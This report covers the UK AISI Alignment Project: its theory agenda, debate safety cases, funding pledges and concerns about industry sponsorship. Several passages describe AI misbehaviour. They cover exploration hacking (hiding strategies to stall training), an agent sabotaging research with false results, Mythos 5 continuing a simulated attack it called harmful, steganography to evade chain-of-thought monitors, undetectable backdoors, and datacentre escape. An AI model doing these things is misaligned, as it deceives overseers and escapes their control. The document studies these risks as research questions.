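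The version that applicants could read in August 2025 contained an error in its main theorem. It defined stability using conditional probabilities, meaning the chance that one subclaim is true given the answers to others. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found the mistake and joined as co-authors. The corrected version of July 2026 instead uses the probability of each subclaim on its own. AISI had asked in its agenda whether the original definition was the right one. Applicants who built on the 2025 theorem may have had to revisit their work.

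AISI's agenda included several other questions about stability. Engineers can build reliable computers from unreliable parts by adding redundancy, and AISI asked whether a similar theorem could show how to turn unstable arguments in ordinary language into stable ones. Redundancy helps only if the pieces of evidence are independent. If an AI system supported a claim with ten reports that all relied on the same faulty dataset, a judge who counted them separately would be much too confident. AISI therefore asked how researchers could test for independence, both in practice and in their proofs.

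Another group of questions concerned honesty rather than correctness, since an honest system can still be mistaken. If theorists could define honesty precisely, debate might draw out a model's best guess on questions nobody can answer with certainty, perhaps under weaker conditions than the existing theorems require.

### What a safety case based on debate still has to assume

A successful debate protocol would not by itself show that an AI system was safe to use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what else a developer would have to demonstrate. Its example is an AI agent, slightly more capable than people, that does AI research inside a company. The agent might sabotage the research, for example by reporting false results. It works in a datacentre with no outside connection, perhaps for 12 hours at a time. It then sends back something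 like a research paper, and the developers reset the datacentre.

The developers train the agent through debate and keep training it while it works. To argue that it is safe, they have to defend four claims:

- Training has taught the agent to play the debate game well.
- Playing the game well means giving correct answers most of the time.
- The agent's error rate will not rise much once it is in use.
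- The few errors that remain cannot cause unacceptable harm.

The biggest gap is in the claim about training. A model might avoid trying a high-reward strategy so that training cannot reinforce it. Researchers call this exploration hacking. For instance, a debater might never use a good counterargument in order to keep it hidden from people. Its scores could then level off and make training look finished. Buhl and colleagues did not know how to rule this out, though they proposed sampling many answers from a trusted model to estimate how much reward the debater was missing.

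They also had to assume that the human judgements were good enough. Random mistakes should cancel out over many debates, but if most judges shared a prejudice, the model would learn to appeal to it. They had no evidence about stability and left that part of the argument blank. They relied on prover-estimator debate, then unpublished, to deal with obfuscated arguments.

The claim about remaining errors works only when the stakes of each action are low. If the agent takes 1,000 actions with an error rate of 0.5%, the developers should expect about five bad actions, and they have to assume that these are the most damaging five available. The argument holds if sabotage would take many more than five bad actions, but not if one action could be disastrous, as may be true of the most dangerous systems.

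Experiments had given debate only limited support. In the studies Buhl and colleagues reviewed, debate helped judges when the debaters had information the judge lacked, such as a text the judge could not read, but not when they had little or no extra information. The latter case is arguably closer to the real problem, since a highly capable system may reason better than its judge from the same facts. Buhl and colleagues concluded that their argument was "not strong with current techniques".

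An agent may also answer honestly and still behave badly, as Mythos 5 did in AISI's simulations, where it often called its attack harmful but kept attacking. The sketch partly allows for this, because developers would hold debates about the agent's actions as well as its answers. But Buhl and colleagues listed the step from honesty to alignment as an open problem, and Mythos 5's behaviour suggests it is an important one.

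Specialists in other kinds of safety have raised a more basic objection. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases for borrowing a method from safety-critical industries without using it as those industries do. Engineers there use a safety case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards, whereas in alignment work the argument tends to come after development, to justify deploying the system. The criticism seems only partly fair to the debate sketch, which begins with how to train the system and was meant to guide research. It does apply to the sketch's narrow focus, since Buhl and colleagues worked through only one of the three threats they identified and left malicious code and escape from the datacentre for others.

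### Questions for other disciplines

One of the game theory questions is about how to deal with a system whose abilities are partly unknown. In 2015 the economist Gabriel Carroll studied an employer who does not know everything an employee could do. He showed that the employer gets the best guaranteed result by paying the employee a fixed share of the output, because the employee then gains only when the employer does. This result assumes that the employee cannot severely harm the employer, for example through sabotage. In *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, AISI asked what the best arrangement would be without that assumption, given that making an AI system less likely to do harm may also make it less useful. With an answer, a developer could decide how to reward and restrict a model before discovering everything it can do, and would know how much less useful the restrictions would make it.

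Learning theorists study how systems generalise from their training. Developers often train a model further after teaching it to behave safely, and this can weaken the safety training. AISI's *Learning Theory* asked how quickly models forget safety constraints as a result, and whether anyone could prove an upper limit on the rate. With such a limit, a developer could calculate how much further training a model can undergo before its safety tests are out of date. AISI knew of no earlier work on the question.

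AISI's *Information Theory and Cryptography* asked how much information a model could hide in ordinary language, in theory and in practice. This matters for monitoring chain of thought because a model could hide a message from its monitor through its choice of words, a practice known as steganography. If a text has ten places where either of two words would sound equally natural, the choices can encode 1,024 different messages. Secure methods of steganography usually need longer chains of internal calculation than a language model performs, so it is unclear whether a model could learn them. With an upper bound on the hidden information, a developer would know how much a monitor might be missing. The bound could also help show whether having another model paraphrase the text is enough to destroy a hidden message.

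In 2022 the cryptographer Goldwasser, later one of the fund's advisers, and her colleagues showed how to plant an undetectable backdoor in a model, which makes it behave differently when its input contains a particular trigger. Their method relies on a standard cryptographic problem being hard to solve, and it works only for networks with a special mathematical structure. AISI asked whether a more general method exists. If it does, a developer who obtains a model from someone else cannot rule out a backdoor just by examining the model, and will need another defence, such as further training that removes the backdoor.

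AISI asked cognitive scientists whether models would turn out better if developers gave more weight in training to the ratings people were confident about. Developers could discount a person's hesitant judgements, or discount people whose confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy. If this works, they can get a better training signal from the same number of raters. It would probably not help with mistakes that nearly everyone makes confidently, and AISI noted in its complexity theory questions that human biases tend to be shared between judges.

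In *Interpretability*, AISI asked whether researchers can tell from a model's internal workings when it is lying, and how anyone could argue that a lie detector built for current models would work on later ones. A reliable detector would let a developer check a model's answers even when no person can verify them. But researchers can most easily test a detector on lies they already recognise, and it might fail on others.

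### Whether theory will carry over to real neural networks

The main doubt about this agenda is that a theorem may hold for an idealised system but fail for a real neural network. The guarantees for prover-estimator debate apply when training reaches an equilibrium, where neither debater could do noticeably better by changing its strategy. Buhl and colleagues acknowledged significant uncertainty about whether the usual training method, which repeatedly adjusts a network by small amounts, would reach equilibrium in a realistic time. In its questions for learning theorists, AISI noted a "significant gap" between typical training and the theoretical models of it. Researchers still can't fully explain why some ordinary engineering choices, such as particular batch sizes, work better than others.

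AISI argued for theoretical work because experiments on current models may be too weak a basis for trusting much more capable ones, and complete mathematical verification of a large network may never be feasible. Its alignment team therefore chose a middle course, which it called asymptotic guarantees. These are proofs that a system will meet some specification if it has enough training, good enough human data and a large enough network. The team planned to combine these proofs with evidence that real training comes close to those conditions.

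It described several ways to get such evidence. Researchers could ask a non-expert and an AI system to match an expert's performance, then see whether an oversight method helps. They could also have one group train a model to pursue bad goals, and a second group apply an alignment method without knowing what the first had done. If the bad behaviour remained, the method would have failed. The team acknowledged that tasks people can check may be unusually easy for alignment methods. AISI's *Benchmark Design and Evaluation* also asked applicants for ways to turn conceptual problems into measurable tasks, including tests against models that might try to deceive their evaluators.

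Irving addressed the doubt in his October talk. He argued that physicists make progress by studying simplified objects and then checking whether what they learn holds in the real world. He accepted that large-scale training is "a mess", and said that one purpose of the fund was to bring academic ideas into AI labs and test them. He also maintained that if theory reveals a key obstacle, that obstacle exists somewhere in large-scale training too.

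Obfuscated arguments are good evidence for his view, because people found them in experiments and theorists then explained why they were so hard to defeat. The proposed solution, prover-estimator debate, had no comparable evidence behind it. Nobody had tested it empirically when the agenda came out, and AISI invited applicants to try it with human participants. The agenda was a reasonable plan for finding out whether the theory held in practice, which the theorems alone could not show.

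Some of the work could be useful even if debate fails. One commenter on the May agenda did not expect debate to succeed but thought many of the smaller problems would be valuable anyway. The person who replied agreed that it was important for some of the ideas to be independent of debate. Exploration hacking, for example, could undermine any method that relies on rewarding a model for good behaviour.

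How much the guarantees matter depends on what kind of problem alignment is. Irving described two extreme possibilities. In one, capable systems find and exploit every gap between what developers specify and what they want. In the other, developers need only get a system close to good behaviour, and further training will correct what remains. Proofs are more valuable in the first case, as Lincoln's point about optimisation pressure implies, while a combination of imperfect methods might be enough in the second. Irving said that nobody knew which was closer to the truth.

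He also accepted that there was "a real chance that none of the bets work out", but argued that even then, strong evidence that alignment is fundamentally hard would help governments and companies decide which systems to deploy and how much time they need. Such evidence would have to pass the same test as the guarantees, because theorists often prove that a problem is hard in the worst case, and neural networks sometimes do well on such problems in practice.

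## September 2025 to February 2026: 800 applications, a funding gap and the new pledges

By the deadline of 10 September 2025, AISI had received more than 800 expressions of interest from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Some institutions must have sent more than one, which AISI allowed if the projects were distinct. Each submission could be up to 1,200 words long, so the total could have reached about 960,000 words. AISI had planned to assess them all in a week.

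Irving, then AISI's chief scientist, reviewed the applications with the alignment team. AISI shortlisted 101 proposals, about one in eight, and eventually funded 60, which was 59% of the shortlist and at most 7.5% of all applications. It rejected most applicants on the basis of a short form, before anyone had help from a Research Sponsor. This probably favoured people who already knew how to explain their work to alignment researchers, although AISI had set up the fund partly to attract people who did not.

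AISI had told applicants in August that it would not give individual feedback on unsuccessful applications, so a mathematician new to the field could not find out whether a rejected idea was poor or just badly explained. The roughly 700 applicants who missed the shortlist could still revise their proposals for the second round AISI was then planning.

### The funding gap

AISI had also told applicants that it had £15 million to distribute and that the number of projects it funded would depend on their cost. With grants of £50,000 to £1 million, the money could have covered 15 to 300 projects. Applicants were to hear the final decisions between 5 and 19 November.

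On 27 November, eight days after that window closed, Irving (2025) appealed on Bluesky for funders of AI alignment research. He wrote that about 100 of the applications were very promising, and that this left a funding gap of £13–17 million. At the launch, the UK government had already invited other governments, philanthropists and companies to join with grants, cloud computing or investment.

By Irving's figures, the fund needed £28–32 million in total, if he was counting from the original £15 million. Funding all 100 promising applications at the later average of about £450,000 per project would have cost £45 million, £30 million more than the original fund. Irving was probably working from real costs, because the shortlisted teams had submitted detailed budgets six weeks earlier. Most likely, he did not expect to fund every promising proposal. At £450,000 each, £28–32 million would have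 paid for 62 to 71 projects, close to the 60 that won grants. Alternatively, the later total may have included contributions, such as compute credits, that he had left out.

The pledges in February 2026 added £12 million, which still left the fund £1–5 million short by Irving's estimate. That money would have paid for perhaps two to eleven more projects, but 41 shortlisted proposals went without a grant. Lack of money can therefore explain only some of the rejections, and the panel presumably turned down most of the others on their merits.

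The government announced the 60 awards on 20 February, three months after the deadline for notifying applicants, though some may have heard privately before the announcement. The shortage of money probably caused at least part of the delay, since OpenAI said its grant would fund more of the projects reviewers had already approved.

A wait like this is awkward for a research group, because a postdoctoral researcher it has lined up may take another job. A team that got its contract in late February could hardly have started before March. That left at most about a month of the government's financial year, so most of the spending on projects AISI funded directly must have fallen into the following year.

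The applicants were in 42 countries and the winners in eight. Ben Van Roy, a professor at Stanford University, is part of two of the 60 winning projects, according to Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*.

### What each backer pledged

Six organisations joined the nine founding backers in February. Of the six, only OpenAI had a published figure. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* announced a grant of $7.5 million, or about £5.6 million at the time. The grant was for the Alignment Project, not for AISI's own staff or model testing. Some press coverage blurred this distinction. UKTN's *OpenAI and Microsoft pledge millions to fund UK’s AI Security Institute* (2026), for example, named the institute as the recipient in its headline and wrongly described the project as an effort to establish global safety standards.

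Renaissance Philanthropy, a US non-profit that runs research funds for donors, helped administer OpenAI's grant. AISI also lists it as a new backer, but neither AISI nor OpenAI said whether it contributed its own money. Its involvement suggests that OpenAI's money may have reached researchers without passing through the UK government's accounts. If so, those researchers may have signed a contract that differs from the government's standard one on matters such as intellectual property and termination.

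Microsoft's contribution is unknown. UKTN's "millions" covers both companies together, and OpenAI's pledge alone is in the millions. Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost* also gave no amount for Microsoft.

The published totals put a rough upper limit on Microsoft's contribution. Subtracting OpenAI's £5.6 million from the additional £12 million leaves about £6.4 million for Microsoft, the other four new backers and any founding backers that increased their contributions. If Microsoft's contribution counts towards the total, it cannot be much more than £6.4 million and could be far less.

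It is also unclear whether Microsoft gave cash. In its press release, the UK government wrote first that both companies had pledged "new funding", then that OpenAI was giving £5.6 million with "additional support from Microsoft and others". Microsoft sells cloud computing and could have contributed credits, as AWS had. That would fit the phrase "additional support", but nothing in the announcements confirms it. GovConExec reported that Microsoft was already working with the UK government on a separate AI project, a framework for evaluating deepfake detection tools.

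The other new backers were:

- the AI Safety Institute in Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, which made Australia the third country with a government body in the coalition;
- the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools money from several donors;
- Sympatico Ventures, a venture capital firm.

Sympatico Ventures was the second venture investor in the coalition, after the Safe AI Fund. Venture investors normally buy shares in companies, so their money may not have gone to any of the university projects among the 60. Google and Meta did not join, although an adviser to the fund works at Google DeepMind.

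CIFAR's contribution repeats an earlier pledge rather than adding a seventh. On 19 February, Brooks announced on CIFAR's website that CIFAR was committing CAN$1 million to the project, the same amount that the Canadian AI Safety Institute had promised through CIFAR at the launch. Only the choice of four Canadian projects to receive the money was new. These projects also belong to the Canadian AI Safety Institute's own research programme, where they brought the total to sixteen, so adding together the projects announced by the two programmes would count them twice.

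### Why OpenAI gave the money

OpenAI justified the grant by arguing that AI companies and outside researchers are suited to different kinds of alignment research. It said companies like itself are uniquely placed to do work that needs the most capable models and a great deal of computing power. Outside researchers often find such work difficult. But OpenAI added that "in many kinds of useful inquiry, labs do not retain a comparative advantage", referring to conceptual, theoretical and exploratory work, including ideas that might not fit any one organisation's plans.

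In economics, comparative advantage depends on how much better someone is at one task than at another, relative to other people. Suppose a researcher at a lab is slightly better at theory than a university professor, but ten times as productive at experiments because only the lab has the model. The lab should put that researcher on experiments and leave the theory to the professor. On this reading, OpenAI could believe its own theorists were excellent and still have good reason to pay for theory elsewhere.

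The topics OpenAI picked out from the fund's agenda fit the argument well. It mentioned cognitive science, cryptography, information theory, economics, game theory and computational complexity. A complexity theorist does not need a large model to study whether the estimator in prover-estimator debate could ever be efficient. OpenAI did not mention interpretability or AI control, where access to models matters more.

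The division is less clear when the theory has to be tested, because it takes large training runs to find out whether real training would bring two debaters close to the equilibrium that the proofs assume. The labs have a clear advantage there. The fund's compute credits help, but a university group with a grant of a few hundred thousand pounds cannot train a frontier model. Some of the theoretical work will therefore be useful only if a lab later tests it, and OpenAI did not commit to doing so when it announced the grant.

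Labs may also gain an advantage in theoretical work as their models get better at mathematics. A lab with a stronger model than the public has could prove theorems faster than outsiders with the same ideas. OpenAI's argument would still hold for choosing research questions and for studying how people judge and make mistakes.

OpenAI's other main reason was that its own approach might fail. Its alignment work relies heavily on what it calls iterative deployment, which means releasing gradually more capable systems, strengthening the safeguards and learning from the problems that appear. This works best when problems show up early and are small enough to fix. OpenAI acknowledged that progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI) might depend on breakthroughs that "change the shape of the alignment problem", and that today's dominant methods might not scale as it expected. It wanted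 outside researchers to do "foundational, conceptual, and uncorrelated work" in case either proved true.

It matters whether the approaches are uncorrelated. If two approaches to alignment each have a 50% chance of failing, and they fail for unrelated reasons, the chance that both fail is 25%. If they share a hidden flaw that accounts for every failure, the chance is still 50%, and the second approach adds nothing. A field in which every lab uses similar training methods is closer to the second case, even if the labs work separately.

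The amount of this kind of insurance the Alignment Project provides depends on which projects it funds. Much of AISI's published agenda concerned debate, a method that came out of OpenAI, so part of the fund's work has the same origins as the labs' own research. An economist's model of incentives or a physicist's study of training seems more likely, if it fails, to fail for different reasons than the labs' methods. The fund supported people from both fields. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice-president of research, similarly argued that the field needs independent teams that test different assumptions.

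OpenAI said it chose this fund because AISI already had a coalition of backers, a working process for awarding grants and a large pool of proposals that experts had reviewed. OpenAI could therefore fund projects quickly without running a competition like the one it ran for its Superalignment Fast Grants. This also made the grant unusually easy to give at short notice, less than three months after Irving publicly identified the shortage.

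OpenAI wrote that its money did not create a new selection process "nor influence the existing process", but would increase the number of already-vetted projects that the fund could support in the current round. This is believable because applicants had written their proposals by mid-October 2025, before OpenAI was publicly a backer, so they had little reason to tailor them to it.

The statement leaves some doubt. The fund's rules allowed each funder to score applications by its own criteria, and OpenAI did not identify the projects it funded. OpenAI's account is complete if AISI simply worked further down a ranked list. But if funders could choose among approved projects, a company might have influenced which ones got its money without affecting their approval. OpenAI's wording seems to rule this out, although a funder can also influence research in less direct ways.

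OpenAI described the fund as "one of the largest" dedicated efforts to support independent alignment research. MLex's *OpenAI gives $7.5m to UK's global Alignment Project for AI safety* (2026) turned this into a claim that it was the largest of its kind. OpenAI's wording is safer, because Open Philanthropy had planned to spend $40 million on its 2025 call for technical safety research. OpenAI's contribution was equal to 37% of the fund's initial £15 million.

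### The announcement in New Delhi

David Lammy, the deputy prime minister, and Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, announced the pledges and the awards as the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi ended. Lammy presented them as part of building safety into AI from the outset. Narayan said that trust was one of the biggest barriers to AI adoption and that alignment research "tackles this head-on". The government had made the same economic argument when it launched the fund in July, but this time it added examples of what adoption could bring, including faster medical scans and new jobs.

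The argument is only partly convincing. People may distrust AI because it makes factual errors, threatens their jobs or uses their data, and alignment research would do little about some of these. A theorem about debate won't reassure many hospital patients either. The argument is stronger for organisations that want to let AI agents act on their behalf, because they need evidence that the agents will stay within set limits.

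Sources differ on whether the announcement came on Thursday 19 or Friday 20 February. MLex recorded OpenAI's statement at 18:03 GMT on Thursday. The UK government's website also dates its press release to Thursday, but the text refers to "today (Friday 20 February)". GovConExec reported that the government made the statement on Thursday, while UKTN put it on Friday. The time difference with India may explain this. New Delhi is five and a half hours ahead of London in winter, so a release published in London after 18:30 on Thursday would have appeared on Friday in New Delhi.

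The summit was the fourth in a series that began at Bletchley Park in 2023. Perrigo (2026), reporting for TIME, called it the largest AI summit ever held, with hundreds of thousands of people attending over six days. DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026) noted that safety was not a core theme, unlike at Bletchley. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) described a decisive shift from theoretical hazards to spreading the benefits of AI around the world.

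Governments at the summit adopted the New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact. News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported that 88 countries and international organisations had endorsed it, and Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) later put the total at 89 countries and the European Union. Bhavsar's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) reported that the United States, China and the UK had all endorsed it. One of the declaration's seven themes is secure and trusted AI. Its principles are voluntary, according to CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration*, so endorsing it did not oblige governments to fund or require safety research.

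Companies made two promises of their own in the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which the Indian government announced on 19 February. They agreed to improve the data available to policymakers on how people use AI in the real economy, and to strengthen the testing of AI systems in different languages and cultural settings. The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* listed all four technology companies backing the Alignment Project (OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon) among the signatories, along with Google, Meta and Indian developers such as Sarvam AI.

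Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) called these "a pair of safety commitments", which seems to overstate how much they concern safety. The testing promise has some bearing on safety, because a safeguard that works in English may fail in Hindi or Tamil, but the data promise is mainly about economics. Neither addresses whether a model might pursue goals its developers did not intend. Asianet Newsable's *New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments unveiled at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) described the whole framework as voluntary.

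The second International AI Safety Report, which more than 100 experts had produced shortly before the summit, was more relevant to alignment. Computer Weekly said it showed a high degree of uncertainty about how AI will develop and what risks it poses. The report assessed evidence but did not fund research. The Alignment Project's announcement was more concrete than anything the summit produced on alignment, since it included a sum of money and 60 recipients. However, the project was a British initiative whose announcement ministers timed for the summit, and the participating countries had not negotiated it there.

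### What the new money paid for

If the 60 projects shared £27 million, they received an average of £450,000 each. At that average, the original £15 million would have funded about 33 projects, and the £12 million added later about 27. OpenAI's £5.6 million, which was 21% of the total and 47% of the additional money, would have funded about 12.

| Source of money | Amount | Share of the £27 million | Equivalent number of projects |
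|---|---|---|---|
| Funding at launch | £15 million | 56% | 33 |
| OpenAI | £5.6 million | 21% | 12 |
| Microsoft and all other additions | about £6.4 million | 24% | 14 |

The percentages and project numbers do not add up exactly because of rounding, and the totals are also rounded. The Canadian government had put the launch funding at £15.9 million. Adding £12 million gives £27.9 million, which is consistent with AISI's "over £27 million" and would make the average £465,000.

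Compute credits could matter more, because it is still unclear whether the total includes those that AWS offered at the launch. AISI told applicants that £15 million was available for distribution and described a compute budget separately, which suggests that the total excludes the credits. If the total includes £5 million in credits, at most £22 million was left in cash and investment, or about £367,000 per project, and OpenAI's share of the £22 million was about 25%. Any credits from Anthropic or Microsoft within the total would reduce the cash further.

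The difference matters because credits are worth much less to some projects than to others. For a team that would have bought the same computing power anyway, £100,000 of credits is nearly as good as £100,000 in cash, but a cryptographer may have little use for them. Credits can also cost the donor less than their face value, since a cloud company values them at the price it charges customers.

By August 2026, AISI had written on the fund's website that it had awarded over £27 million to over 60 projects in the first round. The average of £450,000 depends on this account, because it was less clear in February whether all of the money was for these projects. The UK government then described the £27 million as "now available" and backing some 60 projects, but promised a second round in the same press release, so some of the money could have been meant for later applicants. OpenAI, however,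 wrote that its grant was for projects in the current round. If AISI had kept some of the money back in February, the first 60 grants averaged less than £450,000.

An average can also misrepresent the typical grant. The four Canadian projects each received only CAN$165,000 (about £90,000) for their first year. If they are among the 60 and their grants are part of the £27 million, the other 56 averaged about £476,000. Some projects may have received close to £1 million, which would leave many others well below the average.

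For the same reason, "12 projects" is only a measure of the size of OpenAI's grant. The company may have paid for six expensive projects, 30 cheap ones or a share of all 60. Without OpenAI, fewer than 12 projects might have gone unfunded, because Irving had also been appealing to other donors and one of them might have filled part of the gap. But his appeal had been public for almost three months, and even with OpenAI's money the fund raised slightly less than the minimum he had asked for. Without that money, several of the projects would probably have had to wait for a later round or find funding elsewhere.

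## Whether research paid for by AI companies is independent

OpenAI describes the research it is helping to fund as independent because people outside the frontier labs carry it out. That sense of the word leaves open whether the labs can influence the research through their funding.

### The case for research outside the labs

Irving changed his mind about outside research while he was at AISI. When he left DeepMind, he believed that most of the safety work he wanted to do fitted better inside an AI company, which has deeper access to the best models and can run experiments at full scale. He called this "a bad take" in *Reflections on AISI*, his May 2026 post announcing his departure. Some work does go most smoothly inside a company, such as research that needs complete access to a frontier model's internals. But he thought people in the labs could easily come to see that part of the field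 as the only important part. He wrote that this, along with cultural preferences and some groupthink, meant their safety efforts "tend to fall within a fairly narrow space of available strategies". He thought it far from clear that those strategies would be enough.

Irving had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, so he knew the culture he was criticising. But he was about to start a non-profit for alignment research, which gave him an interest in the conclusion. He gave no examples of strategies the labs neglect. OpenAI had made a similar argument when it announced its grant, but it discussed only which work suits a lab and didn't mention groupthink.

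If Irving is right, outside research is valuable mainly because it differs from what the labs do. Company money could then do harm even if nobody distorted a result, by drawing outsiders towards the questions the labs already ask. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) offers some evidence of this happening in AI research generally. Industry-funded papers increasingly cite each other, cite work without industry funding less often, and tend to cite recent work. Part of this may be harmless, since companies presumably fund fast-moving topics where most of the relevant papers are recent and industry-funded. Citation counts can't show whether the funders or the researchers chose the topics.

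### What drug trials show about sponsorship

The best evidence on whether sponsors influence results comes from medicine. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* explains that most trial reports declare who funded them, and that trials in the same area are often similar enough to combine. The Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) pooled 75 papers that together compared more than 8,000 trials.

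Industry-sponsored studies reported favourable results on whether a drug or device worked 1.27 times as often as other studies (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37), and favourable overall conclusions 1.34 times as often (1.19 to 1.51). Neither interval includes 1, the value for no difference. If 50 of every 100 studies without industry money favoured the product on both measures, about 64 of every 100 sponsored studies would report favourable results and 67 would draw favourable conclusions. The estimate for harmful side effects was too imprecise to be useful.

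Lisa Bero, the review's senior author, told the University of Sydney (2017) that it provided "definitive evidence" of bias in drug studies. That claim is stronger than the review's own rating of the evidence, which was moderate quality for results and low quality for conclusions. Companies may also choose to test products that are more likely to work, which could explain some of the gap.

Lundh and colleagues found no difference between sponsored studies and other studies in how well they randomised patients or followed them up, and the sponsored ones were better at keeping patients and doctors unaware of who received which treatment. But the sponsored studies' conclusions agreed less often with their own results. The reviewers judged that the usual tools for assessing bias could not explain the difference.

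One likely explanation is the choice of comparison. *The Impact of Industry Funding on Randomized Controlled Trials of Biologic Therapies* examined 157 trials from three leading journals and found that those with industry funding were more likely to test a drug against a placebo or against nothing. A drug can beat a placebo and still be worse than the one doctors already prescribe. Similarly, if an alignment team compared a company's oversight method with no oversight instead of the best rival method, the result could make the company's method look good even if the experiment was carried out without error.

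The Alignment Project mixes company money with public and charitable money, which may make the research it funds slightly more independent. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that results favoured the sponsor in 92% of the 303 trials funded by industry alone and 80% of the 106 funded jointly by industry and others. However, the difference may arise because companies pay alone for the trials they are most confident about, and the comparison includes no trials without industry money.

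The analogy with medicine fits some of the fund's projects better than others. A drug company pays to test its own product and earns more if the test succeeds. Whether a proof about prover-estimator debate is correct doesn't depend on who paid for it, and outsiders can check it, as they did when they found the mistake in the 2025 theorem. Money can still influence which theorems people try to prove, and checking a proof won't reveal that. The risk of bias is greater when a grantee evaluates a model or safeguard that one of the fund's backers sells.

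### Who chose the projects

OpenAI says its money went to proposals that reviewers had already approved, which answers the charge that it got weak projects funded. It is less clear whether OpenAI could choose among the good ones. AISI's guidance to applicants let every funder apply its own criteria, but when AISI answered applicants' questions, it mentioned only "certain funders", without naming them.

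Suppose 40 approved proposals were waiting for money and ten of them looked for weaknesses in methods that OpenAI uses. OpenAI's grant could pay for about 12 projects of average cost, and a random selection of 12 would include three of the critical ones on average. A company that preferred to avoid such work could choose only from the other 30, which were also good enough to be approved. There is no public evidence that OpenAI did this, and it could remove the doubt by listing the projects it paid for, as CIFAR did.

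The scoring rule may have mattered more for Anthropic and AWS, the only companies publicly backing the fund while the panel worked in autumn 2025. Both had offered compute, so their preferences would have affected a team that needed large experiments more than a theorist who needed none. AISI has not published any funder's scores, so outsiders cannot tell whether either company used the rule.

### Publication and the next grant

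Medicine also shows why the right to publish matters. According to *The Impact of Industry Funding on Randomized Controlled Trials of Biologic Therapies*, when industry funds a trial, unfavourable results are less likely to be published and favourable ones often appear in several publications. Anyone who combines the published trials will then overestimate how well the drug works.

The government's contract leaves grantees free to publish, but other funders may set restrictions. The reporting rules provide a partial safeguard. AISI requires every grantee to submit a final report on its findings and outputs, so it would learn of a failed experiment even if the team never wrote a paper about it. However, AISI did not promise applicants that it would publish these reports, so other researchers might not learn of the failure.

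Alignment researchers could copy an easy remedy from clinical research, which is to disclose what part funders played in a study. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, which accompanies a widely used guideline for reporting trials, says that researchers should describe every funder, the type of funding, and the funder's part in designing, running and analysing the trial. One of its model statements says that the funders had no role in any of this. A grantee could add such a sentence to a paper without waiting for AISI to require it.

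Researchers' dependence on their next grant is harder to guard against. Most of the fund's projects last between 6 and 24 months, and by August 2026 AISI was telling researchers that a similar programme was unlikely that year, although it expected to run other academic grant schemes. Many grantees will therefore soon need money from elsewhere, and some may hope for a job at a lab or access to its models. A researcher who drops a critical question to protect these prospects never writes the proposal, so there is no record of the decision. The coalition's breadth offers some protection, because only four of its 16 members are technology companies and a group that offended one of them could still approach the other members.

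### AISI as the tester of its backers' models

AISI also has to judge the products of companies that support its fund. Irving described part of its work as trying to break developers' defences. When AISI began its research on control, no developer had such defences against its own models, so the researchers had to simulate them. *Reflections on AISI* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have since deployed monitors of this kind. Both companies back the fund, so AISI now has reason to look for faults in its own partners' safeguards.

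OpenAI's grant gives it little direct influence over this testing, because the grant went to the fund, while the UK government pays for AISI itself. AI companies probably have more influence through their control of access to models. They grant this access voluntarily, and AISI advertises its "priority access to top models" to people it wants to recruit. A company that disliked a finding could make its next model harder to test without changing its research grants, and it could have done so before it gave the fund any money.

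So far AISI has been willing to embarrass its backers, as its findings on Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra show. Outsiders can't check whether it has softened or held back other findings.

### Two advisers with other roles

The UK government named Zico Kolter and Yoshua Bengio as advisers when it launched the fund. Each has another role that overlaps with his advisory one, but the two overlaps differ.

Kolter sits on the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation and chairs its Safety and Security Committee. The foundation says the committee oversees safety and security practices across all of OpenAI, including the business. He therefore helps guide a research fund that OpenAI pays into, while the institute that runs the fund tests the models his committee is responsible for. UK AISI introduced him on the fund's website only as a professor and head of department at Carnegie Mellon University, though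 Transformer mentioned his OpenAI connection in its report on the launch.

Kolter was advising the fund almost seven months before OpenAI announced its grant, so he cannot have received the position in return for the money. OpenAI and AISI did not mention him when they announced the grant. There is no public evidence that he took part in deciding to give it or in choosing projects, and no public statement that he recused himself from those decisions.

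Bengio, one of the fund's advisers, founded LawZero, a non-profit that received one of its grants. LawZero's Scientist AI project was the first of three that AISI described when it announced the awards. In that announcement, AISI said that Bengio had founded LawZero but not that he advised the fund. On its page listing the advisers, AISI gave his university posts but left out LawZero.

The main protection in both cases is that the advisers do not score applications, though they may influence which topics the fund favours. It is unknown whether Bengio gave any advice relevant to LawZero's subject, and the project might well have won a grant anyway, given his standing in the field.

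AISI's published rule on conflicts of interest for the fund is a single sentence, in which it told applicants that it would consider conflicts from the first stage of review onwards "to ensure fair assessment". It did not define a conflict, explain who had to declare one, or say what would happen next. AISI may have detailed internal rules, as government departments usually do, but it has not named the expert reviewers or reported how many of them, if any, withdrew from a decision.

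Some overlap is hard to avoid in a field this small. Paul Christiano, who wrote the 2018 debate paper with Irving and Amodei, joined Kolter's committee in September 2026. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reports that he had previously advised the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, AISI's American counterpart. A fund that excluded everyone with ties to a lab or a possible grantee would lose many of the people best able to advise it. Disclosing those ties would let the fund keep these advisers, and in Kolter's and Bengio's cases it would have taken one more line on a web page.

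### Criticism of the pledges

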